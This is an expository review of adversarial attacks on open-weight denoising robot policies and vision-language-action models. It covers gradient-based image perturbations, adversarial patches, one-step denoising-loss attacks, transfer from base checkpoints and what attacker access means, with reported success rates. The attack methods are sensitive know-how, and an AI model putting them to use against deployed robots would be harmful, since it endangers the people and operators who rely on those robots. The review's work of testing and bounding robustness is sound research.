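# White-box attacks on open-weight robot policies: when access to the denoising process is a realistic assumption

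## How a denoising robot policy works and what "access" to it can mean

A robot policy is a learned model that maps a robot's observations to its next actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output motion for an arm, a gripper or a mobile base. Some VLAs and many smaller policies produce that motion by denoising, which means they start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of actions. Developers have published the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) of several such policies, and anyone can download them.

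A white-box attack begins with a copy of the policy. The attacker uses it to compute which change to the camera image would disrupt the robot's motion most, then makes that change either physically, in view of a robot running the same policy, or digitally, in its camera stream. In simulation, these attacks often bring a policy's success rate close to zero. It is harder to say whether they threaten robots in use, because firms and laboratories often train a published policy further on their own data before deploying it, and may never release the result. In that case, the attacker has only the published version, which is close to the deployed policy but not identical.

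Whether a white-box attack is realistic therefore depends largely on what "access" means, and the word covers very different situations. This section first describes how the policy produces one stretch of motion.

### From random numbers to motion

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a design with two learned parts that many later policies share. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe the scene. A second network denoises random numbers into actions, using the features at every step so that the actions suit the scene. Researchers call this conditioning on the image. The encoder runs once for each sequence of actions, however many denoising steps follow. This saves a good deal of computing, but it also means that a disturbance in the image enters every step through the same features.

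The output is an action chunk, a short run of future actions. The robot executes the first few and drops the rest. It then replans, which means the policy takes new images, draws new random numbers and computes the next chunk. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that later attack papers often target. This policy takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and returns 50 actions at a time. Robots that accept 50 commands a second execute 25 of these actions and replan every half second. Slower arms, at 20 commands a second, execute 16 and replan every 0.8 seconds. New camera images don't affect the motion until the robot replans. An attack through the camera has to be present when the policy takes its images, and it has to work whatever random numbers the policy then draws.

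In a diffusion policy, one denoising step is

A(k−1) = α · [A(k) − γ · ε(o, A(k), k) + n]

A(k) is the unfinished chunk with k steps still to go, so k counts down from K, the total number of steps, to 0. The observation o consists of the image features and any other input to the policy. ε is the denoising network's estimate of the noise still in A(k), and γ sets how much of that estimate to subtract. The term n is fresh random noise with standard deviation σ, and α is a scaling factor, usually a little below 1. The values of α, γ and σ change with k on a fixed schedule. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps but ran their real robots with 10, using a faster sampling method called DDIM, and generated a chunk in about a tenth of a second on an ordinary graphics card.

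π0 uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion with simpler arithmetic:

A(τ + 1/K) = A(τ) + v(A(τ), o)/K

τ (tau) measures progress through the denoising, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk, and is unrelated to the robot's clock. A(τ) is the unfinished chunk at that point, o is the observation, and K is the number of steps, 10 in π0. The network's output v is a velocity, the direction and speed at which each number in the chunk should change. The formula divides v by K because each step covers 1/K of the denoising.

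To train v, developers take a chunk A that a human operator demonstrated, draw random noise w, and mix the two as A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)w. As τ grows, the mixture moves from w towards A at the constant velocity A − w, which the network learns to output.

For example, suppose a chunk is a single number and the only right action is 1. Solving the mixture formula for w and substituting into 1 − w gives the velocity (1 − A(τ))/(1 − τ), which is the distance left divided by the time left. With K = 4 and starting noise 0, the velocity starts at 1, so the first step moves the chunk to 0.25. At τ = 0.25 the velocity is 0.75/0.75, which is again 1, and it stays 1 for the remaining steps. Starting at −1 doubles the distance, so the velocity is 2 throughout.

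| τ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(τ), starting noise 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A(τ), starting noise −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both starts end at 1 because the example allows only one right action. Real tasks often allow more than one. In one of Chi and colleagues' tests, the robot could go round a block on the left or the right, and the starting noise helped determine which. If +1 and −1 were equally good in the example above, an exact flow would carry every start above zero to +1 and every start below zero to −1. The starting noise is therefore an input to the policy, even though nobody normally chooses it. In flow matching, and in diffusion with DDIM (where σ is 0), it is also the only source of randomness, so the same observation and starting noise always give the same chunk.

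### What a gradient gives the attacker

To disturb a policy through its camera, an attacker needs to know which pixels matter and whether to raise or lower their values. The attacker can measure the damage with a number L, such as the squared distance between the chunk the policy computes from an altered image and a chunk known to be good. The gradient of L with respect to the image lists how fast L would grow if each colour value of each pixel rose slightly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 entries.

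Someone who has the weights can compute the whole list at once by backpropagation, which is also used in training. The computer runs the policy forwards, then applies the chain rule backwards from L through the denoising steps and the vision encoder to the pixels. Unlike training, the attack changes the images and keeps the weights fixed. Someone without the weights can only estimate the list by altering the image and observing the output, in the crudest method one pixel value at a time.

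Projected gradient descent turns the gradient into a perturbation by repeating a small update:

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇L), −b, b)

δ is the change to the image, ∇L the gradient, and η the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, up or down. The clip function cuts back any change larger than the bound b, and this is the "projection" in the name. (The "descent" comes from the equivalent habit of minimising −L.) Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, used a step of 1/255 and, in their main runs, a bound of 4/255, which is one and four brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. A pixel value whose gradient stays positive rises by one level in each of the first four rounds and then stops. A human would have trouble seeing the result.

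Random noise lowers a policy's success rate far less than a perturbation computed from the policy's gradients. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, attacked policies that Chi and colleagues had released. In a simulated task called Can, one of these policies succeeded in 92% of runs with clean images, 88% with random noise added, and 2% with a perturbation computed from gradients for each new frame. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the gap between 92% and 88% could easily be chance, but the drop to 2% is far too large for chance to explain.

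A patch is an image pattern that covers a small part of the view. Its area is limited instead of its brightness, so the attacker can set the pixels inside it to any value but can't change the rest of the image. To make a universal patch, which is fixed in advance for many scenes, the attacker averages the gradient over many images.

Backpropagating through the complete denoising process takes a lot of computation because the gradient has to pass through the network once for every step. Chen and colleagues avoided this by adding known noise to a good action chunk, running the network once, and looking for image changes that made it predict that noise incorrectly. This is still a white-box attack on a denoising policy, even though the gradients never pass through the whole chain. An attacker who has the weights can backpropagate through every step but does not necessarily need to.

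### Five things that "access to the denoising process" can mean

"Access to the denoising process" most often means computing gradients through one's own copy of the exact model that the victim runs. The attacker does this on their own hardware, perhaps weeks ahead, and needs no contact with the robot's computer, so no password, network connection or malicious software is required. This is usually called offline access. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), for example, gives the attacker the architecture and weights to prepare a patch offline, but no access to the model once the robot is running.

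Most papers on VLAs assume similar access. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier attacks that need some or all of the victim's parameters and three that need another VLA as a stand-in. It finds no earlier attack that needs neither. The list includes both policies that denoise and policies that output actions as word-like tokens, so it is evidence of what researchers usually assume about VLAs in general, not about denoising policies in particular.

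Gradients on a related model give an attacker weaker access. The attacker prepares the perturbation on a model that resembles the victim's and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it still works on the victim's model. The related model may be the published checkpoint from which the deployed policy was derived, or a policy that someone else trained from the same checkpoint. Pang and colleagues use a more distantly related model, the vision-language model from which developers built the VLA. It answers questions about pictures and outputs no actions, so it has no denoising process for a gradient to pass through. Any damage the patch does must come through the visual and language parts that the two models share.

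An attacker without suitable weights may still be able to query the policy, which means supplying inputs and observing outputs. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) counts discrete actions, continuous trajectories and numerical scores as outputs. A language model on a public website is easy to query, but querying a robot policy may mean arranging objects on a table and filming what the arm does, or gaining access to the link between the robot and the computer that runs its policy. Black and colleagues, for example, ran π0 for their mobile robot on a separate computer over Wi-Fi. Denoising also makes the results harder to interpret, because the policy draws new noise each time and two identical queries can return different action chunks. The attacker has to repeat queries to distinguish the effect of an altered image from chance.

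A different kind of access, run-time access, lets an attacker read the victim's intermediate values while the policy runs. These include the current camera frame, the features, the starting noise and the half-denoised chunk. To read them, the attacker needs a foothold on the computer that runs the policy or on a connection to it. How much this adds depends on what the attacker already has. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, point out that DDIM and flow policies are deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. So an attacker who has the exact weights and can read the full observation and the starting noise can recompute every later value on their own computer. An attacker who reads the half-denoised chunks without having the weights gets their values but no gradients.

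Being able to read the live camera frame can, by itself, make a large difference to an attacker. Chen and colleagues compared "offline" perturbations, fixed in advance from training data, with "online" ones recomputed for each frame. Both kinds are added to the camera image digitally and rely on the policy's weights. In Lift, a task in which the robot picks up a small cube, the policy succeeded in every clean run. It still succeeded 94% of the time under a fixed perturbation designed to push it towards a chosen wrong action, but only 2% of the time when the perturbation was recomputed for each frame. Lift is the extreme case, since the fixed perturbation was already very effective in most of their other tasks, but it shows that an attack that works with live frames may not work with a pattern prepared beforehand.

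The attacker in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) computes a small set of patches offline, using gradients backpropagated through the frozen denoising chain. During the attack, the attacker overlays a patch on every frame of the camera stream and steers the robot by switching between patches from a keyboard. When the overlay stops, the policy returns to its trained behaviour. The attacker needs the weights only to prepare the patches. The live attack requires control of the camera stream, which downloading the weights does not provide.

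The strongest form of access is the ability to change the policy's noise, intermediate values or weights while the robot is in use. The best evidence of what changing the noise alone can do comes from work on improving robots. Wagenmaker and colleagues left a trained policy untouched and trained a small second model to pick its starting noise; in some real-robot tasks, success rose from 20% to 90% within 50 attempts. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, found that even one constant noise vector, used for every chunk, improved a frozen policy on 46 of 51 tasks. Both methods worked without access to the weights or intermediate steps. The studies didn't look for noise that causes failure, so their figures don't measure how well an attack would work, but they leave little doubt that whoever sets the noise can strongly influence the robot's motion. Zhao, Liu and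 colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, studied an attacker who alters a small number of weights in a deployed model's memory, and tested the attack on models including GR00T N1.7, a flow-matching policy.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the United States government's standards agency, NIST (2025), separately classifies what the attacker can do. The taxonomy lists submitting queries, controlling the model's parameters and altering source code as separate capabilities. Its example of source code an attacker could alter is the random number generator, which produces the starting noise in a denoising policy. An attacker may know a policy's weights from a published checkpoint without being able to replace its starting noise, or the reverse.

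For robot policies, white-box access means having the exact architecture and weights of the attacked policy, so that the attacker can compute gradients. NIST uses nearly the same definition for attacks on a model's inputs, but its general definition also includes the training data. Black-box access means no knowledge of the deployed weights. Some black-box attackers can query the policy and others cannot, so a paper has to state which it assumes. *When Alignment Fails* calls the black-box attacker the most realistic one for deployed VLAs and reserves white-box access for measuring the worst case. This common view assumes that the deployed weights are secret, which they are not when a robot runs a published checkpoint unchanged.

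Grey-box access covers everything between black-box and white-box access, and the label is too broad to be informative. NIST speaks of "a range" and gives two contrasting examples: an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the parameters but not the training data. By the second example, a person who downloads the exact policy but has never seen the demonstrations it was trained on is a grey-box attacker, though most robotics papers would call that person a white-box attacker.

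The papers differ just as widely. Zhang and colleagues describe *ADVLA* as a grey-box attack. Their attacker has the victim's vision encoder and the layer that passes its features on, and can compute gradients through both, but has neither the language model nor the part that outputs actions. The attacker can therefore compute how the features depend on a pixel, but not how an action does. This access was enough to attack OpenVLA, a policy that outputs tokens and does no denoising. After six rounds at the bound of 4/255, every run on the simulated benchmark LIBERO failed, compared with about 25% with random noise under the same bound.

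Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, also use the term "gray-box", for an attacker who can query the policy and use whatever internal information the optimisation requires. In their method, that information includes gradients for updating the patch and the model's attention maps, which show the parts of the image it weighs most. The attacker cannot change the weights or command the robot, and must finalise the patch after seeing only the opening frames of a run. In the LIBERO suite that tests spatial instructions, 33% of runs failed when the attacker saw 10 opening frames, and 72% failed when they saw 40. The main limit on the attacker in this experiment is how much of the run they have seen, which the term "gray-box" does not convey.

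Two other senses are in use. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows the type of algorithm and the architecture and trains a substitute. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has the full public base model but has never seen or queried the private version trained from it. This second sense comes closest to the situation of a robot whose owner has adapted a published policy.

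Other researchers do not always accept a paper's own label for its attack. Pang and colleagues classify *ADVLA* as a white-box attack because it needs parameters from the victim model, and EDPA as a transfer-based black-box attack. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, argues however that EDPA is not fully black-box because, although "model-agnostic", it still relies on the encoder's internal representations.

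## The case for assuming full access

Researchers who assume the attacker has the exact weights defend the assumption with two arguments. The factual argument is that attackers have the weights because developers have published them. The methodological argument is that testers should evaluate a policy as if attackers had the weights, whether or not they do. Papers often fail to distinguish these arguments, although they need different evidence. If a company retrains a published policy and keeps the new weights private, the methodological argument still applies, but the factual one does not, at least in its simple form.

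A developer who withdraws a published checkpoint cannot withdraw the copies that other people have already downloaded. Some of those people run the weights unchanged, since part of the appeal of a pretrained policy is that it saves them from training their own. An attacker who targets their robots doesn't need to steal or guess anything about the model. This argument for assuming full access covers only robots that run published weights, and we can't tell how many do from the fact that the weights were published.

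### Kerckhoffs's principle

The methodological argument is much older than machine learning. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, as given in English in *Increased security through open source* (2008), is that a system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The designer must assume that the enemy knows the method, though Kerckhoffs did not ask armies to publish it, and put all the secrecy into the key, which is small and easy to replace. An army that loses its cipher equipment can then carry on by changing the key.

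*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, applies the principle to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows the model and the defence completely. It lets the defender keep a small secret only if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system.

The weights of a privately retrained policy are hard to replace and to keep secret, which counts against treating them as a secret key and the architecture as the public method. Replacing leaked weights takes another training run, and the new weights may share the old weaknesses. Every query also reveals something about the weights, because all the policy's outputs depend on them. Anyone who can buy or borrow the robot can also open it. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) recommends taking robots apart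 to find their flaws, and says this can reveal everything except volatile secrets, such as keys that vanish from memory when the power goes off. Weights on a robot's own drive have to survive a power cut, so a teardown could expose them unless the manufacturer encrypts them or runs the policy on a remote computer.

It is much more reasonable for a defender to keep the starting noise secret than the weights. A denoising policy samples new noise for every action chunk, and Carlini and colleagues list fresh run-time randomness among the things a defender may fairly withhold. Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector added to every output, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. By this standard, the attacker in a fair test knows the weights, the denoising schedule and the noise distribution, but not the particular draw. An operator who fixed the noise to one constant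 vector, as Patil and colleagues did to improve performance, would lose that unpredictability.

The principle is less well supported than its reputation suggests. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) points out that the usual reasons for it are claims about economics and human behaviour, not computer science, and calls for firmer theoretical and empirical foundations. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies the principle to AI, objects to secrecy as the main protection but accepts it as one measure among many. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that secrecy helps against a first-time attack, when the attacker has not learned from earlier attempts.

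A person who leaves a printed pattern near a robot once and never sees what happens can't learn from the attempt, although someone who watches the robot for a week can. Keeping weights private therefore gives an operator some protection, and Kerckhoffs's principle is best read as a warning against relying on that protection.

### What a worst-case test can bound

Worst-case testing is useful even when nobody wants to attack the system. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A search for the most damaging input might find the failure. If a determined search finds nothing, that is strong evidence that chance won't cause a failure either.

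White-box access makes the search for attacks as strong as possible, because an attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can and can also compute gradients. If both face the same limits on how they may change the image, robustness against the attacker with the weights therefore implies robustness against the one without them, but not vice versa.

In practice, a test delivers less than this. Let S(δ) be the policy's success rate under a perturbation δ, and let b be the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The worst case is the minimum of S(δ) over all permitted δ. Computing that minimum exactly is usually infeasible, so the tester runs an attack, which finds one particular perturbation δ′, and

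S(δ′) ≥ min S(δ), taken over all δ with |δ| ≤ b.

The attack shows that the worst case is at least this bad, but it could be worse. If the policy's success rate under attack falls near zero, the policy is not robust, but a high success rate could mean either that the policy is robust or that the attack was poor. Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers quickly broke most published defences against adversarial inputs, and they blame weak evaluations. A common error is to run a standard attack with its default settings against a defence that interferes with gradients. The attack fails, but the damaging inputs still exist and a better-adapted attack finds them. They therefore insist on attacks designed for the system being tested. A denoising policy needs such an attack because it runs a long chain of steps from a random start.

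### The first attack on published diffusion policies

Chen and colleagues designed such an attack in 2024 and knew of no earlier one on diffusion policies in robotics. They used 20 checkpoints that the developers of Diffusion Policy had released. The checkpoints cover ten sets of human demonstrations, with one convolutional (CNN) and one transformer denoising network for each set. Their attacker has the parameters and the training data. Both were public, so the factual argument holds without qualification for these checkpoints.

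The obvious attack compares the finished chunk with a good one and backpropagates the difference to the image. Write one denoising step as A(k−1) = R_k(A(k), o), where o is the observation. The chain rule then gives

dA(0)/do = Σ [∂R_1/∂A(1) · … · ∂R_(k−1)/∂A(k−1)] · ∂R_k/∂o, summed over k = 1 to K.

The network takes the image as input at every denoising step, and the image's effect at each step carries through all later steps. With 100 steps, each update of the perturbation requires running and differentiating the network 100 times, and Chen and colleagues used 50 updates.

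Their one-step alternative measures the error in the network's estimate of known noise n, which the attacker has added to a good chunk A*. With o′ for the altered observation and k for a denoising step picked at random, the loss is

L = average of ‖ε(o′, A* + n, k) − n‖²

The attacker fixes A* + n, which doesn't depend on the altered image, before computing the gradient. The gradient therefore passes through the denoising network only once and then through the vision encoder.

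This is essentially the loss that developers minimise in training. If an attacker raises it for an image, the network stops moving noisy chunks towards good ones for that image. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces A* with a chosen bad chunk and lowers the loss. The network then denoises towards the bad chunk, much as if human operators had demonstrated it for that scene.

For a transformer policy on Lift, backpropagating through the full chain took about 70 seconds per perturbation, a version with eight DDIM steps took about 6, and the one-step loss took less than 2. The one-step attack was also the most damaging. In the untargeted attacks, the policy still succeeded in 100% of runs after the full-chain attack and 90% after the eight-step attack, but only 62% after the one-step attack. In the targeted attacks, the success rates were 52%, 24% and 2%, in the same order. Chen and colleagues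 suspect that the randomness in sampling a whole chunk degrades the full-chain gradient. On another task, PushT, all three methods lowered the score to 0.11, so the one-step loss only saved time. The Lift result illustrates Carlini and colleagues' warning, because a tester who had tried only the untargeted full-chain attack would have declared the policy robust.

The attack's online variant needs live camera frames and uses the policy's own output on the clean images as A*. The offline variant takes its images and good chunks from the training data, so the attacker needs access to that data. A firm that records its own demonstrations may not publish them. Both variants changed each pixel value by at most 3% of its range, or about eight brightness levels.

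The table gives success rates in per cent for the untargeted attacks on policies trained on skilled operators' demonstrations. Each cell gives the transformer's result first and the CNN's second. For PushT, in which the robot pushes a block onto a target area, the figure is the percentage of that area the block covers.

| Task | Clean images | Random noise | Offline attack | Online attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
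| PushT | 75 / 83 | 66 / 87 | 39 / 73 | 19 / 48 |
| Lift | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 62 / 100 |
| Can | 92 / 98 | 88 / 100 | 10 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Square | 92 / 94 | 82 / 94 | 4 / 62 | 0 / 38 |
| Transport | 86 / 88 | 84 / 84 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Tool Hang | 86 / 80 | 82 / 72 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Attacks with full access wrecked most of these policies, but the CNN policy on Lift succeeded in every run under every attack in the table and under the targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They measured how far the attacks moved the vision encoder's features on 1,000 training images, and found that attack success went together with a large shift. This suggests that the encoder is the weak point, although they made the comparison for only two policies.

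The results were less convincing when the attack took the form of a physical object. Chen and colleagues also optimised a patch covering about 4% of the image and placed it on the simulated table. On the Can task, it cut the CNN policy's success from 98% to 16%, while a random patch left it at 90%. Elsewhere, the optimised patch did little more than a random one. On Tool Hang, for example, a random patch cut the transformer policy's success from 86% to 12%, and the optimised patch cut it to 2%. An attacker who has the weights but cannot alter the camera stream is limited to attacks of this kind.

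Attackers did not always need the exact weights either. On Can, with policies trained on demonstrations from multiple operators, an offline perturbation made on the CNN policy reduced the transformer policy's success from 92% to 32%, while one made on the transformer itself reduced it only to 46%. With 50 runs per figure, the difference between 32% and 46% could be chance, but it suggests that a white-box attack can fall well short of the true worst case. Transfer in the other direction was weak. A perturbation made on the transformer left the CNN policy at 78% success, compared with 34% for one made on the CNN policy itself. All of these experiments ran in simulation, and Chen and colleagues tested no defences.

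Later work has relaxed several of these choices. The attacker in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* backpropagates through the whole denoising chain, which is practical because the patches don't have to be ready in real time. Tae and Lee applied the white-box patch attack to a flow-matching VLA. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) optimises patches that drive a VLA towards a chosen action, both with gradients and with only the actions that the victim returns when the attacker submits images and instructions. Studies that test both kinds of access can measure how much the weights help. Pang and colleagues, who use no victim weights, found their attack weak against policies like π0.5, a denoising VLA, and suggest that the repeated denoising steps smooth the perturbation away. If so, exact weights may matter more for attacks on denoising policies than for attacks on others.

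### Five methods under three kinds of access

Kalra and colleagues compared the kinds of access directly. They attacked five ways of training a robot from human demonstrations:

- Vanilla behaviour cloning maps an image straight to an action.
- LSTM-GMM keeps a memory of recent frames and outputs a probability distribution over actions.
- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and picks a good one.
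- Diffusion Policy denoises.
- VQ-BeT predicts actions with a transformer from a learned vocabulary of movements.

The tasks were Lift, Can and Square, in order of difficulty. In Square, the robot must fit a square nut over a peg. Each attack was a universal perturbation, computed offline and added to every frame from both cameras. It could change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels, about twice the limit Chen and colleagues used.

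In the white-box arm, the attacker computed the perturbation on the victim policy. In the grey-box arm, the attacker knew the victim's training method but not its weights, and used another policy of the same type. In the black-box arm, the perturbation came from a policy trained by a different method. The table shows the victim's success rate in per cent. The last column gives the result for the most damaging of the four black-box sources. The table omits IBC on Can and Square, where IBC almost never succeeded even without an attack.

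| Task and victim | No attack | Random noise | White-box | Grey-box | Strongest black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift: Vanilla | 97 | 100 | 7 | 77 | 93 |
| Lift: LSTM-GMM | 95 | 41 | 0 | 23 | 11 |
| Lift: IBC | 76 | 76 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Lift: Diffusion Policy | 100 | 100 | 47 | 97 | 99 |
| Lift: VQ-BeT | 100 | 100 | 41 | 100 | 99 |
| Can: Vanilla | 76 | 72 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Can: LSTM-GMM | 90 | 83 | 5 | 48 | 11 |
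| Can: Diffusion Policy | 97 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Can: VQ-BeT | 97 | 93 | 1 | 30 | 50 |
| Square: Vanilla | 50 | 64 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Square: LSTM-GMM | 51 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square: Diffusion Policy | 96 | 96 | 1 | 12 | 87 |
| Square: VQ-BeT | 59 | 68 | 2 | 10 | 22 |

The white-box figures come from 150 runs each, the grey-box figures from 60 and the black-box figures from 90. Some figures vary widely between random seeds. The 47% for Diffusion Policy on Lift, for example, has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across three seeds.

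For Diffusion Policy, the value of exact weights depended on the task. On Lift, neither transferred attack had a noticeable effect, so almost all the damage depended on having the exact weights. On Can and Square, a perturbation made on another diffusion policy did nearly as much damage as one made on the victim. An operator would therefore gain little protection on those two tasks by switching to another private set of weights of the same type. However, both policies had learned the same task with the same kind of encoder, and Kalra and colleagues used one collection of demonstrations per task. An attacker targeting a firm's private task has no policy this similar to work from.

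The paper's headline result is that white-box attacks cut average success by "at least 65%", but that average covers five methods. On Lift, average success fell from 94% to 33%, while Diffusion Policy alone lost 53% of its success and IBC lost 9%. The largest black-box reductions, 88% on Lift, 99% on Can and 100% on Square, were all for Vanilla or LSTM-GMM policies. The Lift figure is the least impressive, because random noise alone cut LSTM-GMM's success from 95% to 41%. The largest black-box reduction for Diffusion Policy was about two thirds, on Can.

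Diffusion Policy was often the hardest method to attack in the black-box setting, but it was also the most useful for attacking other methods. On Can and Square, perturbations made on it were the strongest black-box attack against each of the other three methods in the table. A published diffusion policy can therefore endanger unpublished policies that have enough in common with it. All five methods used the same image encoder design, ResNet-18, and Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the attacks transfer because of shared visual features, similar architectures or the tasks themselves.

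They also suggest why the methods differ under white-box attack. IBC samples many candidate actions, which may give it some redundancy. In Diffusion Policy, a fixed perturbation enters every denoising step and may push the action chunk in the same direction each time. They did not test either explanation, and the evidence for IBC's robustness comes from the Lift task alone.

### From a public checkpoint to an exposed robot

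Kalra and colleagues justify white-box access by the availability of policies with public parameters, "with no downstream retraining required". In their experiment, this was true of LSTM-GMM, IBC and Diffusion Policy, but they found no public checkpoints for Vanilla behaviour cloning or VQ-BeT and had to train those policies themselves.

The premise is much weaker as a claim about robots in use. The attacked policies learned to lift a cube, move a can and place a nut in a simulator. A warehouse robot has different cameras, lighting and objects, so there seems to be little reason to run one of these checkpoints on it unchanged. The claim is strongest for large published VLAs such as π0, whose developers trained them on data from real robots. Even for these models, the share of owners who skip further training has to be measured separately, because attack results don't show it.

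For a public checkpoint to expose a robot, the robot must run those exact weights, and the attacker must know which ones they are. The attacker must also be able to change what the cameras deliver. Kalra and colleagues' perturbation covers every pixel of two camera views, and having the weights doesn't give an attacker that control over the cameras. The perturbation must also keep working on real images. Publication establishes only that an attacker could obtain the weights if the robot runs them. It doesn't show that the robot is exposed, although the transfer results rule out the opposite inference, that a robot with private weights is safe.

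Defenders of the white-box assumption can reply that a worst-case figure is useful even if real attackers rarely achieve it. *When Alignment Fails* takes roughly this position. Tae and Lee call their attacker "intentionally conservative", meaning that it cannot alter the model and gets no feedback from the running robot. The attacker still has complete knowledge of the model.

Assuming full access is sound for testing defences. A developer who claims that a modified policy resists image perturbations should have to demonstrate this against an attacker who knows the modification, because weights leak, employees leave and attackers adapt. The assumption also helps a buyer who wants assurance that doesn't depend on a supplier's secrecy. If a policy withstood strong, well-designed white-box attacks, the buyer could worry much less about weaker attackers using the same kind of perturbation.

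Assuming full access is much less useful for estimating risk, because in most results so far the policy fails, and failure under a white-box attack is weak evidence of what a weaker attacker could do. White-box attacks reduced Diffusion Policy's success rate to about zero on both Can and Square, while the strongest black-box attack left it at 31% on Can and 87% on Square. The white-box figures alone would make the two policies look equally exposed. Carlini and colleagues note that studying a real attacker who cannot access the model calls for a very different evaluation from studying worst-case robustness. A worst-case study of a robot policy can assume access to the weights, but a paper that warns about robots in use needs evidence that an attacker could get those robots' weights.

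## The case for an attacker who holds only a related model

Many researchers treat privately retrained weights as the normal case and give the attacker only a related model, but they disagree about how closely related it should be. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who prepares a patch on a public checkpoint that shares the private policy's architecture or starting weights. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has a public VLA but no access to the victim's internals. Pang and colleagues give the attacker no VLA, only the public vision-language model on which the victim was built.

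Researchers outside robotics also study attackers who hold only the public base model, both for vision-language models (the Simulated Ensemble Attack) and for language models (*One Leak Away*).

*When Alignment Fails* calls the black-box attacker the most realistic but offers no evidence about deployed robots. That attacker observes the policy's outputs, which for many robots would take more effort than downloading a base checkpoint. An attack that needs less access to the weights is therefore not always easier to carry out.

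How dangerous an attacker with a related model is depends on how much of an attack survives when the attacker computes it on the wrong model. One way to measure this is

R = (F_transfer − F_random) / (F_exact − F_random)

F_random is the victim's failure rate under a patch of random pixels, F_transfer is its failure rate under a patch computed on a related model, and F_exact is its failure rate under a patch computed on the victim itself. R is 1 when access to the victim's own weights gives the attacker no further advantage, and 0 when a patch from the related model works no better than random pixels. Subtracting F_random matters because any patch hides part of the scene and looks unfamiliar, which alone makes some policies fail. The papers do not report R, but some of them give the figures needed to calculate it.

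### From a base checkpoint to its fine-tuned version

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to this threat in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They attacked three policies fine-tuned for LIBERO, using patches computed on each policy's base model. One of the three, OpenVLA-OFT, is OpenVLA trained further with a newer recipe. Only π0 denoises.

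Their attack, EDPA, never computes an action. The vision encoder divides the image into small squares and produces a feature vector for each. Let p_i be the vector for square i in the clean image, p′_i the vector for the same square once the patch is in view, and w_j the vector for word j of the instruction. EDPA looks for a patch that makes two quantities large:

C = average over i of −log [ exp(cos(p_i, p′_i)/T) / Σ_j exp(cos(p_i, p′_j)/T) ]

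D = average over i and j of |cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j)|

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and T is a constant. C grows when a square's clean features match the altered features of other squares better than its own altered features, so that the features no longer encode what is where. D grows when the patch changes how closely the squares match the words. In the main runs, C had 80% of the weight. Since both quantities depend only on the encoders, an attacker can compute them on a base checkpoint as easily as on the victim.

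The patch covered about 5% of the image. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each view. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed, averaged over LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each.

| Victim | No patch | Random patch | Patch from base model | Patch from victim's encoders | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 75.1 | 100 | 0.53 |
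| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 29.8 | 64.8 | 0.31 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 | 0.17 |

Against the denoising policy, a patch made with the base model did about a sixth of the damage of one made with the victim's own encoders. The corresponding value for OpenVLA is probably too high, because its failure rate cannot exceed 100% and the figures may therefore hide part of the advantage of having the exact encoders.

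Xu and colleagues compare the transferred patches with runs without a patch and describe them as keeping "significant attack effectiveness". In that comparison, failures rose by 49.8 percentage points for OpenVLA, 27.0 for OpenVLA-OFT and 9.3 for π0. A random patch accounts for about half of the rise for π0. The remaining 4.5 points are a small gain for someone who wants to stop a particular robot, but they are unlikely to be chance, since the base-model patch did more damage than the random one in all four suites and each suite's figure averages three sets of 500 runs.

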